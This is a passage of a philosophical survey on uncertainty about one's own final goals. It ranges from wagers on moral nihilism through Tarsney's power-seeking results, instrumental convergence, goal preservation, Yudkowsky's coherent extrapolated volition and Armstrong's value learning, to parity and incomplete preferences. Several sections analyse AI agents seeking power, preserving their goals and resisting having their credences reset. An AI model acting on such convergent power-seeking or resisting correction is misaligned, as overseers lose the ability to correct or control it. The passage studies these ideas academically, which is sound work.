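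The simplest explanation is that nobody should be certain that suffering wouldn't matter in a purely natural world. But Carlsmith shows that being slightly less certain isn't enough. Suppose a person gives 10% credence to the extra moral facts, 1% to things mattering without them, and 89% to nihilism. Martha offers two buttons. The red one saves one life if the extra facts exist, and the blue one saves nine lives if they don't. The person chooses red, because 10% × 1 is more than 1% × 9, and so prefers a 10% chance of saving one life to a 90% chance of saving nine. If the person also thinks that everything matters ten times as much when the extra facts exist, they choose red whenever blue would save fewer than 100 lives.

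Carlsmith's deeper objection is that people may still care about things even if nihilism is true. If there are no facts about what anyone ought to do, there is no fact that people ought to be indifferent to burning children. He imagines a court deciding whether to accept a deal in which children are burned only if nihilism is true. The judge asks a representative of each possible world whether the court should refuse. The representative of the nihilist world has to admit that nothing "should" happen there, and the judge approves the deal. If the judge had asked what each representative wanted, the nihilist world's representative would have objected desperately. Carlsmith sees no reason why the court should consider only what ought to happen and ignore what people want.

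A defender of the wager can reply that decisions are about what one ought to do, and that wants without justification shouldn't count. Carlsmith doesn't claim to have settled this, and he accepts that the wager is better than despair for people who would otherwise stop caring about everything. But his objection extends Fabulich's point to anyone who has preferences. An agent can ignore the case in which nothing matters objectively only if it has nothing to lose in that case. Yudkowsky's blank reasoner has nothing to lose, but it also has the least reason of any agent to think that searching will do more good than harm.

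### Pursuing what helps with almost any goal

A more modest approach is to do whatever would be useful for most of the goals the agent might turn out to have. In the forum post *Terminal goal vs Intelligence*, a crowd cannot work out which alternative is best but may find out later, so one man proposes choosing the alternative that leaves the most freedom to change the decision. Similarly, a car buyer torn between speed and safety could rent a car for a month and keep the purchase money.

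Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro developed a related idea, instrumental convergence, to predict the behaviour of AI systems whose goals people don't know. They argued that staying alive, gaining resources and keeping one's goals intact help with a very wide range of final goals. An agent unsure of its own goal is in a similar position to the people making these predictions, since it doesn't know what its later self will try to achieve.

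Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how far the idea holds for power. He considers an agent that maximizes expected utility, with a utility function drawn at random under three conditions. The odds cannot favour one outcome over another or rule out any region of possible utility functions, and they must give no chance to functions that value all outcomes equally, since an agent with such a function would have no goal.

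Each position the agent could be in offers a set of lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with their probabilities. The agent can bring about any lottery in the set by following a suitable plan. Roughly, an agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney makes "wider" precise in four ways, and proves results about how a random agent would choose between a more powerful position and a less powerful one.

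| What the more powerful position offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| All the other position's lotteries and some extra ones | Is more likely to choose power, but not certain to |
| Lotteries that extend beyond the other position's in every direction | Chooses power with probability 1 |
| The same as the first row, but only after some outcomes swap places | Is at least as likely to choose power |
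| The same as the second row, but only after some outcomes swap places | Is more likely to choose power, but not certain to |

The first row resembles a choice between a voucher for car A and a voucher for either A or B. An agent that prefers A is indifferent between the vouchers and flips a coin, while one that prefers B takes the voucher for either car. Ignoring ties, a random agent is equally likely to prefer A or B, so it takes the voucher for either car 75% of the time. In the second row, the extra power lets the agent move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, whatever its goal is.

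The third row is weaker because having more options doesn't help if they are the wrong ones. In Tarsney's example, going up gives a 1/2 chance of outcome 1, a 1/3 chance of outcome 2 and a 1/6 chance of outcome 3. Going down offers a choice of two lotteries, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Both make outcome 2 more likely and outcome 1 less likely than going up does. Anyone who prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 will therefore go up, even though going up offers only one lottery. A random agent is as likely to prefer outcome 1 as outcome 2, so it is equally likely to go either way.

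Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will prefer. Suppose there are three outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and get each of the other two with probability 1/2. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. An agent that values two of the outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 can expect 1 from the first position and 4/5 from the second. An agent that values only one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 can expect 1/2 from the first and 3/5 from the second. Which position is better therefore depends on the agent's goal, specifically on how many of the outcomes it values.

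Tarsney acknowledges that real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, so options that fit the first two rows are rare. His results are more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. An agent with almost any goal would find such power attractive unless the drawbacks or risks were high.

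Gaining information fits the theory better when it uses no resources. An agent can always ignore what it learns, so such information never reduces its set of lotteries. This suggests an answer to Bostrom's worry that searching for the right goal might do as much harm as good. If the agent is as likely to have a goal that forbids searching as one that requires it, those possibilities cancel, and the practical usefulness of knowing the right goal remains as a reason to search. But this argument needs evenly balanced probabilities over goals, a much stronger assumption than knowing nothing. It also needs the search to be safe and to use few resources.

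Several philosophers doubt that instrumental convergence supports such general conclusions. J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some means are useful for most goals but doesn't think seeking power is one of them. He points out that if "power" just means the ability to pursue one's ends without any downside, then power is useful by definition, which is uninteresting. Tarsney replies that his results also show agents will sometimes run a small risk of a bad outcome to gain power. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, such as raising the probability of achieving it.

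An objection in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) matters more for an agent with several goals. Something that helps with one goal may not help with the whole set. A soldier who wants to see home again has a reason to stay alive, but may have to risk death if he also wants to protect the rest of his unit. Unless we know how much each goal matters to him, we cannot say whether he has more reason to stay alive or to take the risk.

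Keeping options open also has a time limit. The buyer can rent a car only while there is more to learn about speed and safety. After that, the money is useful only for buying a car, and the buyer has to choose between A, B and C.

### Describing doubt in terms of present preferences

On Bostrom's view of rationality, if the buyer knows all about the three cars and prefers C, then C is the rational choice. The buyer doesn't need to work out how many points of safety a point of speed is really worth, because preferring C shows that C comes out best at the buyer's own rate. An enormous threat about slow cars in a pamphlet should not determine the choice either, unless the buyer cares about the threat.

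The view that present preferences settle what is rational has to explain why people seem to be uncertain about their goals. Suppose an AI wants to make as much water as possible, then learns that water can contain either ordinary hydrogen or deuterium, a heavier form, and isn't sure which kind it was supposed to make. After reflection, it might conclude that it wanted heavy water all along. On this view, its goal never changed, and it only learned a fact about that goal. It might instead decide to put 90% of its resources into heavy water and 10% into ordinary water, in which case it has a single preference for a mixture. If one part of the AI keeps undoing the other's work, it may be a matter of definition whether this is one conflicted agent or two agents with clear goals.

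These descriptions can imply different acts, although some people think the choice between them is arbitrary because an observer sees only the agent's acts, which depend on probability multiplied by utility. Suppose the AI has 0.9 credence that heavy water is the right kind and values every litre equally. Each litre it switches from ordinary to heavy water adds 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to its expected total, so it should make only heavy water. It would split production 90 to 10 only if each additional litre were worth less than the last, for instance if the value of each kind rose with the logarithm of the amount.

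As in the car example, only the uncertain AI will give up anything to find out which kind is right. If the conversion is irreversible, it may also wait for an answer before converting all its ordinary water.

The present-preference view can still describe the uncertain AI as having one fixed goal, to make whichever kind of water it would endorse on reflection. The AI is then unsure about a fact, which is what it would endorse. Some AI researchers have proposed idealized preferences of this sort as a target for machines. Bostrom's account allows an agent to have such a goal but doesn't require it, and the Duke Nukem player may not care what reflection would recommend.

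Similarly, if an agent knows in advance that its goal will change, we can describe it as having one constant goal. A commenter on *Terminal goal vs Intelligence* describes an agent that makes cups until 2025 and paperclips afterwards. Its single goal all along could be described as "cups until 2025, thenceforth paperclips".

But if one can redescribe every case of doubt or change as a fixed preference, an agent learns little about what its present preferences are from being told to follow them. And the person choosing between the violin and fencing may have no preference to follow, in which case that person has no utility function to maximize under Bostrom's definition.

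### Whether moral doubt changes what one ought to do

Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson also reject hedging between moral theories, because they think doubt about facts affects what a person ought to do but doubt about morality does not. Their reason isn't that people should follow their own preferences. Robinson, in *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant If Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?*, calls philosophers who take this position "Excluders". Some of them say that people are to blame for moral mistakes in a way that they aren't for factual ones, perhaps because people can discover moral truths by thought alone. Harman and Weatherson also object to wanting to do "whatever is right". They think a good person cares directly about things such as other people's welfare. Other Excluders doubt that anyone can find a coherent rule that takes moral doubt into account.

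Abelard Podgorski tried to refute this position with a case in which doubt about facts depends on doubt about values. Heloise receives a box from an angel, who knows what is good and always tells the truth. The angel says that something very good will happen if she opens it. She hears a squeal that only two creatures make, the azzip and the buzzip. She gives equal credence to two theories of value. On Theory A, releasing an azzip is worth +1 and releasing a buzzip is worth −2. On Theory B, the values are swapped. The box therefore holds an azzip if Theory A is true and a buzzip if Theory B is true, and she doesn't know which.

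Suppose Theory A is true. Podgorski argues that an Excluder has to use the true values and Heloise's credences about the creatures, which makes opening the box worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5. On this view, she should leave it closed. The result is the same if a truthful devil brings the same box and says that opening it will be very bad, because her credences about the creatures don't change. But she should obviously open the angel's box and not the devil's.

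Robinson answers that the calculation leaves out the most important fact, which is what the angel or devil said. Heloise is certain that the angel is trustworthy, so she can assign +1 to opening the angel's box without knowing which theory is true. Robinson compares this to a friend offering you one of two kinds of pie from a strange bakery. One kind is delicious (+1) and the other is full of exploding ink (−2), and you can't tell them apart. If your friend is nice 90% of the time, you can calculate that eating the pie is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 without knowing the bakery's rule for naming its pies. If an enemy who is nice only 10% of the time offers the pie, eating it is worth −1.7.

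Robinson concludes that such cases don't refute the Excluders, although the Excluders may have to give up the usual definitions of factual and moral uncertainty. They could still be wrong. Someone who doesn't know which moral theory is true can only guess how to follow the advice to do what the true one recommends. An Excluder can accept this and say that the person is making a moral mistake, but the person still has to decide what to do. The position is also about morality, so it offers little to someone choosing a car or a hobby.

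### Whether an agent has a reason to keep its goal

An agent that judges everything by its present preferences should judge a change in those preferences the same way. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes an AI that wants to make paperclips and wonders whether it would be better to preserve ecosystems. Since it still has its old goal, it compares the two by how many paperclips each would lead to, and the old one will usually win. But if, for example, a more powerful AI kidnapped it and ordered it to change its goal, giving in might produce more paperclips than refusing.

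Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, dispute the standard argument. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She spends the first day painting, and so working towards her goal, but doesn't press the button. On the second day she stops painting, but she no longer has the goal, so she isn't failing to pursue a goal she has. Southan and colleagues conclude that she is never instrumentally irrational.

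The obvious reply is that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and knows that there won't be one unless she keeps wanting it. Southan and colleagues answer that losing a goal is different from losing a paintbrush. Someone who throws away their brush will later fail to achieve a goal they still have, but Marian will no longer want a blue wall when hers goes unpainted. Critics argue that she is already making a mistake at the time of her decision. In their view, instrumental rationality requires people to take the necessary means to their goals, and Marian refuses to take one while she still wants a blue wall.

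The disagreement depends partly on what having a goal means. Suppose an AI can make 10 paperclips a day for two days, or make 10 paperclips on the first day, switch goals overnight and make 10 cakes on the second. If it scores both days by its present goal, keeping the goal is worth 20 and switching is worth 10. If it scores each day by the goal it will have on that day, both plans are worth 20, so it has no reason to prefer either.

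Under the second way of scoring, the AI would prefer to switch, if it could, to a goal that gave every possible day a score of 1,000, and then do nothing useful. Southan and colleagues aren't committed to this result, because they claim only that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid an agent to give up a goal, not that an agent should adopt whatever goal would satisfy it most. Their claim may be true of goals in the sense of intentions, which people often drop without contradiction. But a utility function that ranks whole futures also ranks those in which the agent loses that function, and will usually rank them low.

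An agent can change its mind about an uncertain goal without abandoning its aim. Suppose the water-making AI starts with a credence of 0.5 in heavy water and raises it to 0.9 after reflection. Its aim was always to make the kind of water it would endorse, so by its present standards it has reason to allow that change. It also has reason to stop anyone from setting the credence to 0.1 without giving the AI evidence.

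## Reasoning about which ends to have

An AI that aims to make whichever kind of water it would endorse on reflection already has a standard for choosing between ordinary and heavy water. A teenager wondering what to do with her life may have no such standard, and instrumentalists think that reasoning cannot give her one. Fehige's *Instrumentalism* (2001) defines their doctrine as the claim that a choice of means can be more or less rational, but that ends, or final goals, cannot. David Schmidtz, Henry Richardson and Elijah Millgram disagree, and each describes a way of reasoning towards an end.

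### Ends that lead to other ends

In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) argues that instrumental rationality is enough to justify choosing a final end. He begins with reasons for running two miles. Someone who runs just to be out running has a final end, and someone who runs to stay healthy has an instrumental end. For someone who wants aerobic exercise, running is a "constitutive" end, because the run is itself the exercise. Schmidtz adds a fourth kind of end, which he calls "maieutic" after Socrates's way of teaching as a kind of midwifery. A person achieves a maieutic end by coming to have other ends.

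His example is Kate, who as a teenager wants to settle on a career but has no idea which one. She decides on surgery, goes to medical school, and comes to pursue surgery for its own sake. Choosing surgery was a means to settling on a career, so she had an ordinary means-end reason to choose it.

Schmidtz argues that surgery need not be only a means for Kate, because people can choose an end for one reason and pursue it for another. Her goal of settling on a career disappears as soon as she reaches it, but her reasons for being a surgeon remain. If she had instead become a surgeon for the prestige, she would lose her reason to carry on once she stopped caring about prestige. Schmidtz suggests that he may have cultivated a love of writing partly because it would help his career, and he could still want to write after he retires. He accepts that whether this happens depends on a person's psychology.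 Some people choose a career for the money and never come to pursue it for any other reason, so the argument doesn't show that the career is a final end for them.

Kate's goal of settling on a career gives her no reason to prefer surgery to playing jazz guitar, because any career would satisfy it. Schmidtz therefore appeals to a wider maieutic end, finding something to live for, which a person can achieve to different degrees. Kate enjoys the guitar, but her friends describe her playing as intolerable, and she wants to be good at what she does. Surgery suits her talents and is hard enough to absorb her without overwhelming her. For similar reasons, coaching children's football may give someone more to live for than trying to end world hunger, even if that person thinks hunger matters more.

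Schmidtz compares this advice to "buy low, sell high", which tells an investor what to aim for but not which shares to buy. If Kate still can't rank her options, he thinks she should eventually pick one and hope to grow into it, just as a car buyer with no clear favourite should at some point stop looking and buy a car.

### Making a vague end definite

Often a person has an end that is too vague to act on. Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, gives the example of Aramis, a French transport project of the 1970s and 1980s. Passengers were to sit down, enter a destination and travel there without stopping or changing vehicles. Many commuters would want that, but nobody could ask a supplier to bid for a part until someone had decided exactly what to build.

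In *Specifying ends* (1994), Richardson distinguishes reasoning about ends both from deducing a conclusion from a rule and from finding means to an end. In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), his test for a good specification is whether it makes an end more definite in the way that best fits all the person's other ends. The person uses trained perception of the situation to notice which of those ends are relevant.

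Suppose Kate's only idea about her career is that she wants to do useful work. She can't look for the best means to this end, because medical research, disaster relief and surgery are all useful and she hasn't decided what kind of usefulness she is after. She also likes working with her hands and wants to live near her father, who is ill. Research wouldn't let her work with her hands, and disaster relief would take her away from her father. If she specifies "useful work" as "operating on patients at the local hospital", she can pursue all three ends without deciding how much usefulness an hour with her father is worth.

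The adjustment can also go the other way. If Kate cares enough about disaster relief, she might specify "living near my father" as "visiting him every month". She might also drop an end altogether. In *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, a review of Richardson's book, Garver describes someone who wants at first to be a doctor but finds law school more appealing the more they see of medicine.

Fit may not narrow the choice to one specification, especially if Kate's ends have no common measure. *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001) warns that the most coherent set of goals may also change radically after a minor change in circumstances. If Kate's father recovers and moves abroad in her third year of medical school, disaster relief may suddenly fit best. Someone who re-specified their ends after every such event might never finish anything, so anyone who reasons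 this way also needs some reason to stick with earlier decisions.

### Learning from experience what matters

Kate has so far worked only with ends she already had. Millgram thinks experience can also give people new ones. *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* (Millgram 1993) tells the story of Michelle, who looks after office plants for a living. She tried to revive a tree that had lost nearly all its leaves, only because replacing it would have been expensive. She pruned it, watered it and applied rooting hormone, and found the work thrilling. She came to care about trees, concluded that she likes the challenge of bringing living things back to health, and decided that her next job would involve it.

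Millgram thinks we can learn what is desirable from experience, much as we learn facts from observation. If you want to know whether there is milk in the fridge, you open the door and look. You don't infer your new belief from other beliefs, though you may later find that you were mistaken. Millgram sees pleasure as a similarly direct but fallible judgment that what you are experiencing is desirable, and displeasure as the opposite judgment. Pat, for example, was a dancer who supported herself by waitressing. She kept losing jobs and crying until she took her misery as evidence about waitressing and realised that she "must not be doing the right thing".

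Millgram calls reasoning from particular experiences to a general conclusion about what is worthwhile "practical induction". A drinker who finds one pint of Guinness worth drinking, and then another, concludes that Guinness is worth drinking. Kate might take a summer job at a hospital because she needs the money. If she finds herself absorbed whenever she helps in the operating theatre, and restless when she files records, she has evidence that surgery is worth pursuing, even if she had no desire to pursue it before.

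An instrumentalist can redescribe all this by saying that Kate always wanted pleasure, predicted from experience that surgery would give her pleasure, and so chose surgery as a means. Millgram thinks this mistakes pleasure, which is evidence, for the goal. People who investigate a question usually end up more convinced than they were, but they are looking for the truth, not a feeling of conviction. If Michelle had wanted only pleasure, she wouldn't really have cared about the trees.

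In a review of *Elijah Millgram, Practical Induction*, Buckareff reports Millgram's further reply that the instrumentalist needs a desire to match each new prediction, and people who enter an unfamiliar area of life often don't have one. Buckareff isn't sure this is enough, since some of the conclusions look like ordinary predictions. The instrumentalist could also propose a very general desire, such as a desire for whatever one would find worthwhile. That desire would match every prediction, but it would give Kate no guidance until she had learned from experience what she finds worthwhile, which is how Millgram says people learn what matters.

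Fehige disagrees with Millgram about the role of pleasure. He holds that something is dear to a person's heart if fully imagining it would please them, and that acting rationally means looking after such things. For Fehige, the pleasant thought makes surgery one of Kate's ends, rather than being evidence that surgery is desirable. Kate can still be wrong about her ends, because she may never have imagined a surgeon's day accurately. A summer in the hospital would then correct her picture of the work. She could learn a good deal from it, but her only reasoning about ends would be finding out what she already cared about.

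### Choices that change the chooser

Kate can sample hospital work through a summer job, but some experiences can't be sampled. The philosopher L. A. Paul called these "transformative experiences" in a 2014 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, they teach a person what something is like, which the person couldn't have learned otherwise, and they change the person's core preferences. Tasting Vegemite for the first time probably does only the first. Paul's main example of an experience that does both is becoming a parent.

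Some philosophers think people can know more in advance than Paul allows. Elizabeth Harman points out that caring for a much younger sibling gives some idea of parenthood. Paul replies that for someone with enough experience of that kind, parenthood wouldn't be transformative. Other people's reports help too, but it can be hard to know which apply. In an example from Sarah Moss, half of all people who go through childbirth call it miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural can't simply assume she has a 50% chance of finding childbirth miraculous.

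Richard Pettigrew argues in the blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* that not knowing what an experience is like poses no special problem for decision theory. An agent who can't imagine the taste of Vegemite can still have credences about how much they would value it, and can average over the possible values. If the agent gives a 0.1 chance to loving Vegemite (+20) and a 0.9 chance to mildly disliking it (−2), tasting it is worth 2 − 1.8 = 0.2, which narrowly favours trying it. Parents may feel pressure to say that they are happy, but an agent deciding whether to have a child can allow for unreliable reports when setting these credences, as with any other evidence.

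Changing preferences are a harder problem, and Pettigrew thinks they do require extending decision theory. Suppose someone now values time with friends above time with a child, and knows that parenthood would reverse this. The ordinary formula uses only their present utilities, although their future self will live with the result. In *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, Sebo and Paul (2019) also ask whether a rational decision should depend only on the preferences a person has beforehand.

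Pettigrew's answer is to treat a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group, an approach he later developed in the book *Choosing for Changing Selves*. The person weights each self's utilities and adds up the results. The last row of the invented scores below shows how much Kate would value each career if she had chosen it.

| | Surgeon | Guitarist |
|---|---|---|
| Kate at ten | 9 | 2 |
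| Kate now | 4 | 6 |
| Kate later, in that career | 9 | 8 |

If only her present self counts, Kate should choose the guitar. The guitar also scores higher, 7 to 6.5, if she gives equal weight to her present and future selves. If her ten-year-old self counts equally as well, surgery scores higher, about 7.3 to 5.3. Surgery also scores higher, 8 to 7.6, if she leaves out her ten-year-old self and gives her future self a weight of 0.8.

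The choice therefore depends on the weights, and Kate needs some basis for setting them. She also has to compare all her selves on one scale, the same difficulty the car buyer had with speed and safety. Giving all the weight to future selves would be simple but has a serious drawback. In one of Schmidtz's examples, a chess grandmaster may be as satisfied as he can be because his devotion to chess has withered his capacity to care about anything else. A person who counted only future satisfaction would have reason to become like him. Schmidtz judges the grandmaster's choice by how much he could have had to live for, a standard independent of his later preferences.

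### What selects the goal that selects goals

Kate's wish for something to live for is a higher-order goal, a goal about her goals. If she adopts surgery as a goal because of that wish, one can ask what basis she has for the wish itself. Appealing to a still higher goal, such as wanting whatever goals she would endorse on reflection, raises the same question about that goal.

In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen presents a dilemma that he names after Hume. If an agent changes its final goal for a reason, its old goal must have fallen short of some standard, and it seems that meeting that standard was the real final goal all along. If the agent changes its goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and the agent has learned nothing. Either way, it seems that nobody can learn a final goal.

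Petersen's own solution is coherence, a standard strong enough to rule out some goals but too formal to be a goal itself. An agent whose goal both requires and forbids paperclips shorter than 20 nanometres has to change something, and it can see this without a separate desire for coherence. Petersen thinks people revise their ends in the same way, as Scrooge does when he comes to value warmth over money. The change could be described as Scrooge finding better means to the happiness he always wanted, but "happiness" is so vague that working out what it consists of amounts to working out what to want.

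But coherence leaves the starting point arbitrary. Petersen cites Allan Gibbard's objection that a Caligula who wanted to maximize suffering could be thoroughly coherent. Kate and Caligula could both remove every contradiction from their goals and still have very different ones. Philosophers call the state in which a person's principles and particular judgments fit together after mutual adjustment "reflective equilibrium". In *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, Millgram argues that people can reach this state only locally, so they can't count on it to reform their views as a whole.

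Richardson allows deliberation to stop without reaching an ultimate principle. In a passage that Garver quotes, he writes that "it is the sovereign deliberator who declares closure". Harry Frankfurt similarly held that people cannot ask how they should live unless they already care about some things. This view describes fairly well how people decide, but it leaves the stopping place arbitrary. If Kate stops at "work that helps people" and someone else stops at "work that pays", neither has a further standard to offer the other. Garver adds that some people have a practical motive for not discussing their ends, because if they accept an end for a reason, a better reason could later overturn it.

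Millgram would have Kate stop at experience, which is less arbitrary because experience can surprise her. She might have expected to love surgery and hated it. But pleasure can mislead people, as it does drug addicts, so they need a way to tell when it does. They can check it only against their other judgments about what is desirable, which is a test of coherence again, whereas someone who doubts their eyes can reach into the fridge and feel the carton.

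In Schmidtz's final model, the justification runs in a circle rather than in a line that ends somewhere. Kate chose surgery to settle on a career, and she wanted a career to have something to live for. Having something to live for strengthens her will to survive, and she needs to survive to go on being a surgeon. People begin with a bare instinct to survive, but it weakens if they find nothing to survive for. Schmidtz compares this instinct to a launching pad, which a rocket leaves behind, rather than to the foundations that a building always rests on. He thinks the circle is not vicious, because each link is a factual claim about human psychology that could be false.

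If every link holds, everything in Kate's circle has a reason. But a guitarist could have an equally complete circle, and so could Caligula if cruelty gave him something to live for. The circle can therefore justify surgery as an end for Kate without showing that surgery is better than the alternatives. Schmidtz also concedes that the argument fails for someone with no desire to live, unless another basic desire, such as a wish to avoid boredom, can take its place.

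### Machines that work out what to want

Petersen raised the dilemma to challenge Bostrom's warning that a superintelligent AI might turn everything, including people, into paperclips. He argues that even this goal is too complex to program in full. The programmers would have to decide whether staples count, and whether a clip still counts if it snaps at a touch or if there is no paper left for it to hold. A superintelligence would have to learn the answers, and in Petersen's view, learning a final goal amounts to reasoning about it.

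Petersen then argues that this reasoning would tend to make the AI ethical. Software can copy and alter itself, so the AI would see no sharp distinction between its future selves and other agents that carry on its goals. It would also see its designers as earlier members of the same line, so finding out its own goal would include finding out what they wanted. Because the designers' goals are connected to other people's, the AI would seek coherence among everyone's goals. It would work out why people want paperclips and make useful ones. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%. His argument doesn't cover an AI with a goal simple enough to program directly, such as making as many copies as possible of one precisely described clip.

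Understanding its designers' goals may not lead an agent to share them. People know that their desires evolved because they helped to spread genes, yet many use contraception without feeling that they have misunderstood their own goals. An AI could likewise learn why its designers wanted paperclips and regard that only as a fact about its origins.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed making an AI's designers responsible for how it should reason about its ends. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but Yudkowsky says his "volition" is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. The AI would apply this idea to all of humanity. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be, and had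 developed further together, and it would act where those wishes agreed.

Yudkowsky describes three ways the prediction can become unreliable. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when Fred has only a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is inconsistency, as when he would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred. All three should make the AI more cautious, and they should weaken a call for positive action faster than they weaken a warning. If people's distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody now understands, the AI might stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it shouldn't fill their lives with them.

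The definition also includes the condition "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Fred may secretly want to murder Steve but wish that he didn't, and the AI should respect that wish. That wish is a higher-order goal, so the regress returns. The designers have to choose an initial procedure for the AI to find out how people want it to extrapolate. Yudkowsky admits that calling a procedure "volition-extrapolating" doesn't make it so, since one could give the same name to a program that imagines Fred as a potted plant and interprets the waving of the leaves as messages.

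Sensible procedures for revising one's desires can lead to different results. Suppose Kate wants to drop any desire she has only because of social pressure, and also wants to drop desires for idle pleasures such as playing the guitar. She has the second wish only because of social pressure. A procedure that applies the first wish first will remove the second, so Kate will still want to play the guitar. A procedure that starts with the second wish will remove her desire to play, and may have no reason to restore it after the first wish removes the second. Both procedures use only Kate's own wishes, and those wishes don't determine which should be applied first.

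Small steps don't guarantee a good result either. In 2013, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagined how his own values might develop if he kept trying to become more altruistic. He extends his concern from humans to animals, then to all living things, and then to everything, including rocks. Because living things destroy so much of what he now values, he finally decides to destroy all life. His original self would be appalled by this decision, even though each version of him approves of the next.

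In a 2019 research agenda, Armstrong proposed staying closer to what people already want. An AI would start from a person's "partial preferences", the small comparisons they make when imagining how things might go. It would give each a weight and combine them into one utility function. It would adjust the weights using the person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. If someone wishes they were less jealous, their jealous preferences would count for less. Meta-preferences could also affect how the AI combines everything else. They can conflict, so the designers still have to supply default rules. Armstrong accepted that different reasonable rules would produce different utility functions, and he aimed for an adequate result that avoids disaster rather than a uniquely correct one.

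These methods all start from what people want. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, argue that machines should also reason about which ends are good. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants machines to be value learners that try to discover human objectives. Wright and Sparks think this improves on fixed objectives, but point out that people sometimes want pointless or bad things. In their view, a machine that efficiently satisfied such wants would not really be intelligent. They think a machine should respond to good reasons for adopting an end, and that this would also explain why it should be uncertain about its ends.

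Designers who accept this still have to give the machine a way to recognise a good reason. If they base it on human judgments, they need a procedure for correcting the mistaken ones, and different procedures may again lead to different ends. If they base it on something else, the machine may reject an end that nearly everyone holds. People would then find it hard to tell whether it had found a better end or had only reasoned its way to something they would hate, as Armstrong's imagined successors do.

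## Leaving a conflict of goals unresolved

Two sensible ways of revising one's goals can lead to different results, and perhaps nothing makes either result the right one. Some philosophers and economists conclude that an agent need not settle such a conflict before it acts. In their view, reason can rule out some acts and permit several others without requiring any of them. A politician torn between a party, the unions and a career could then choose reasonably without ranking the three.

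### Options that an agent cannot rank

An agent has incomplete preferences if it neither ranks two options nor regards them as equally good. Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls this a "preferential gap" and gives the example of someone who can't compare an apple with an orange. This differs from indifference, because someone who is indifferent between the two fruits will prefer the orange if the apple costs a penny more, while someone with a gap may still have no preference.

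The car buyer's scores show the same pattern. The sports car A scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, while the slow car B scores 0 and 10. Suppose adding a £100 fee to A lowers its score by one point under each goal, to 9 and −1. The fee makes A worse under both goals, but A still scores higher than B for speed and lower for safety, so the buyer can't rank the two cars with or without the fee.

The usual defence of complete preferences is that "people, in the end, make choices". *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) replies that people often recognise indecision in themselves, so a theory of their tastes should allow for it. They may fail to compare two options because the descriptions are unclear or because the comparison would take too long. Gustafsson wouldn't count every such case as a gap in their preferences. A person who would reach a ranking after making the comparison has no gap,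 just as a calculator can work out any sum on request without storing the answer. The hard case is a buyer who has compared two cars as well as anyone could and still can't rank them.

### Parity and the small-improvement argument

*The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) discusses the choice between a career in accounting and one in skydiving. Suppose a graduate who knows plenty about both thinks neither is better. A slightly higher salary would improve the accounting career, but the graduate still wouldn't think it better than skydiving. So the two careers can't have been equally good, because anything better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

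Another possible explanation is that one career is better but the graduate doesn't know which, and a small pay rise wouldn't remove that doubt. Or "better" may be too vague to settle the case, as "bald" is for a man with some hair. Chang rejects both explanations. She says the careers are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good.

Chang argues in small steps that such things are comparable. Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary bad sculptor, so they are comparable. Now imagine a series of sculptors from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the last. If a small difference of one kind can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, then Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "comparable" is a vague term, so the argument resembles the ancient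 puzzle in which someone removes grains from a heap one at a time and concludes that a single grain is still a heap. *Parity and Comparability* also objects that the premise about small differences assumes what Chang is trying to prove.

The dispute makes little difference to what the graduate may do. Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, accepts that a person may choose either of two options that are on a par. Choosing either of two incomparable options is also no mistake, but in her view that is only because reason does not apply to the choice. If the options are on a par, a person can still justify the choice.

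### Two rules for choosing without a ranking

The economist Amartya Sen's rule is to choose any act that no other available act beats. This gives a sensible answer in the story of Buridan's donkey, which starves between two haystacks because it can't rank them. Eating from either haystack beats starving, so the donkey should eat, and it may choose either one. Suppose one car beats another only if it scores higher under both goals. Sen's rule then permits A, B and the compromise car C, which scores 6 under each goal.

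The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, which permits an act only if it is best under some admissible weighting of the goals. Let p be the weight on speed and 1 − p the weight on safety. The totals are then

A = 10p,  B = 10(1 − p),  C = 6

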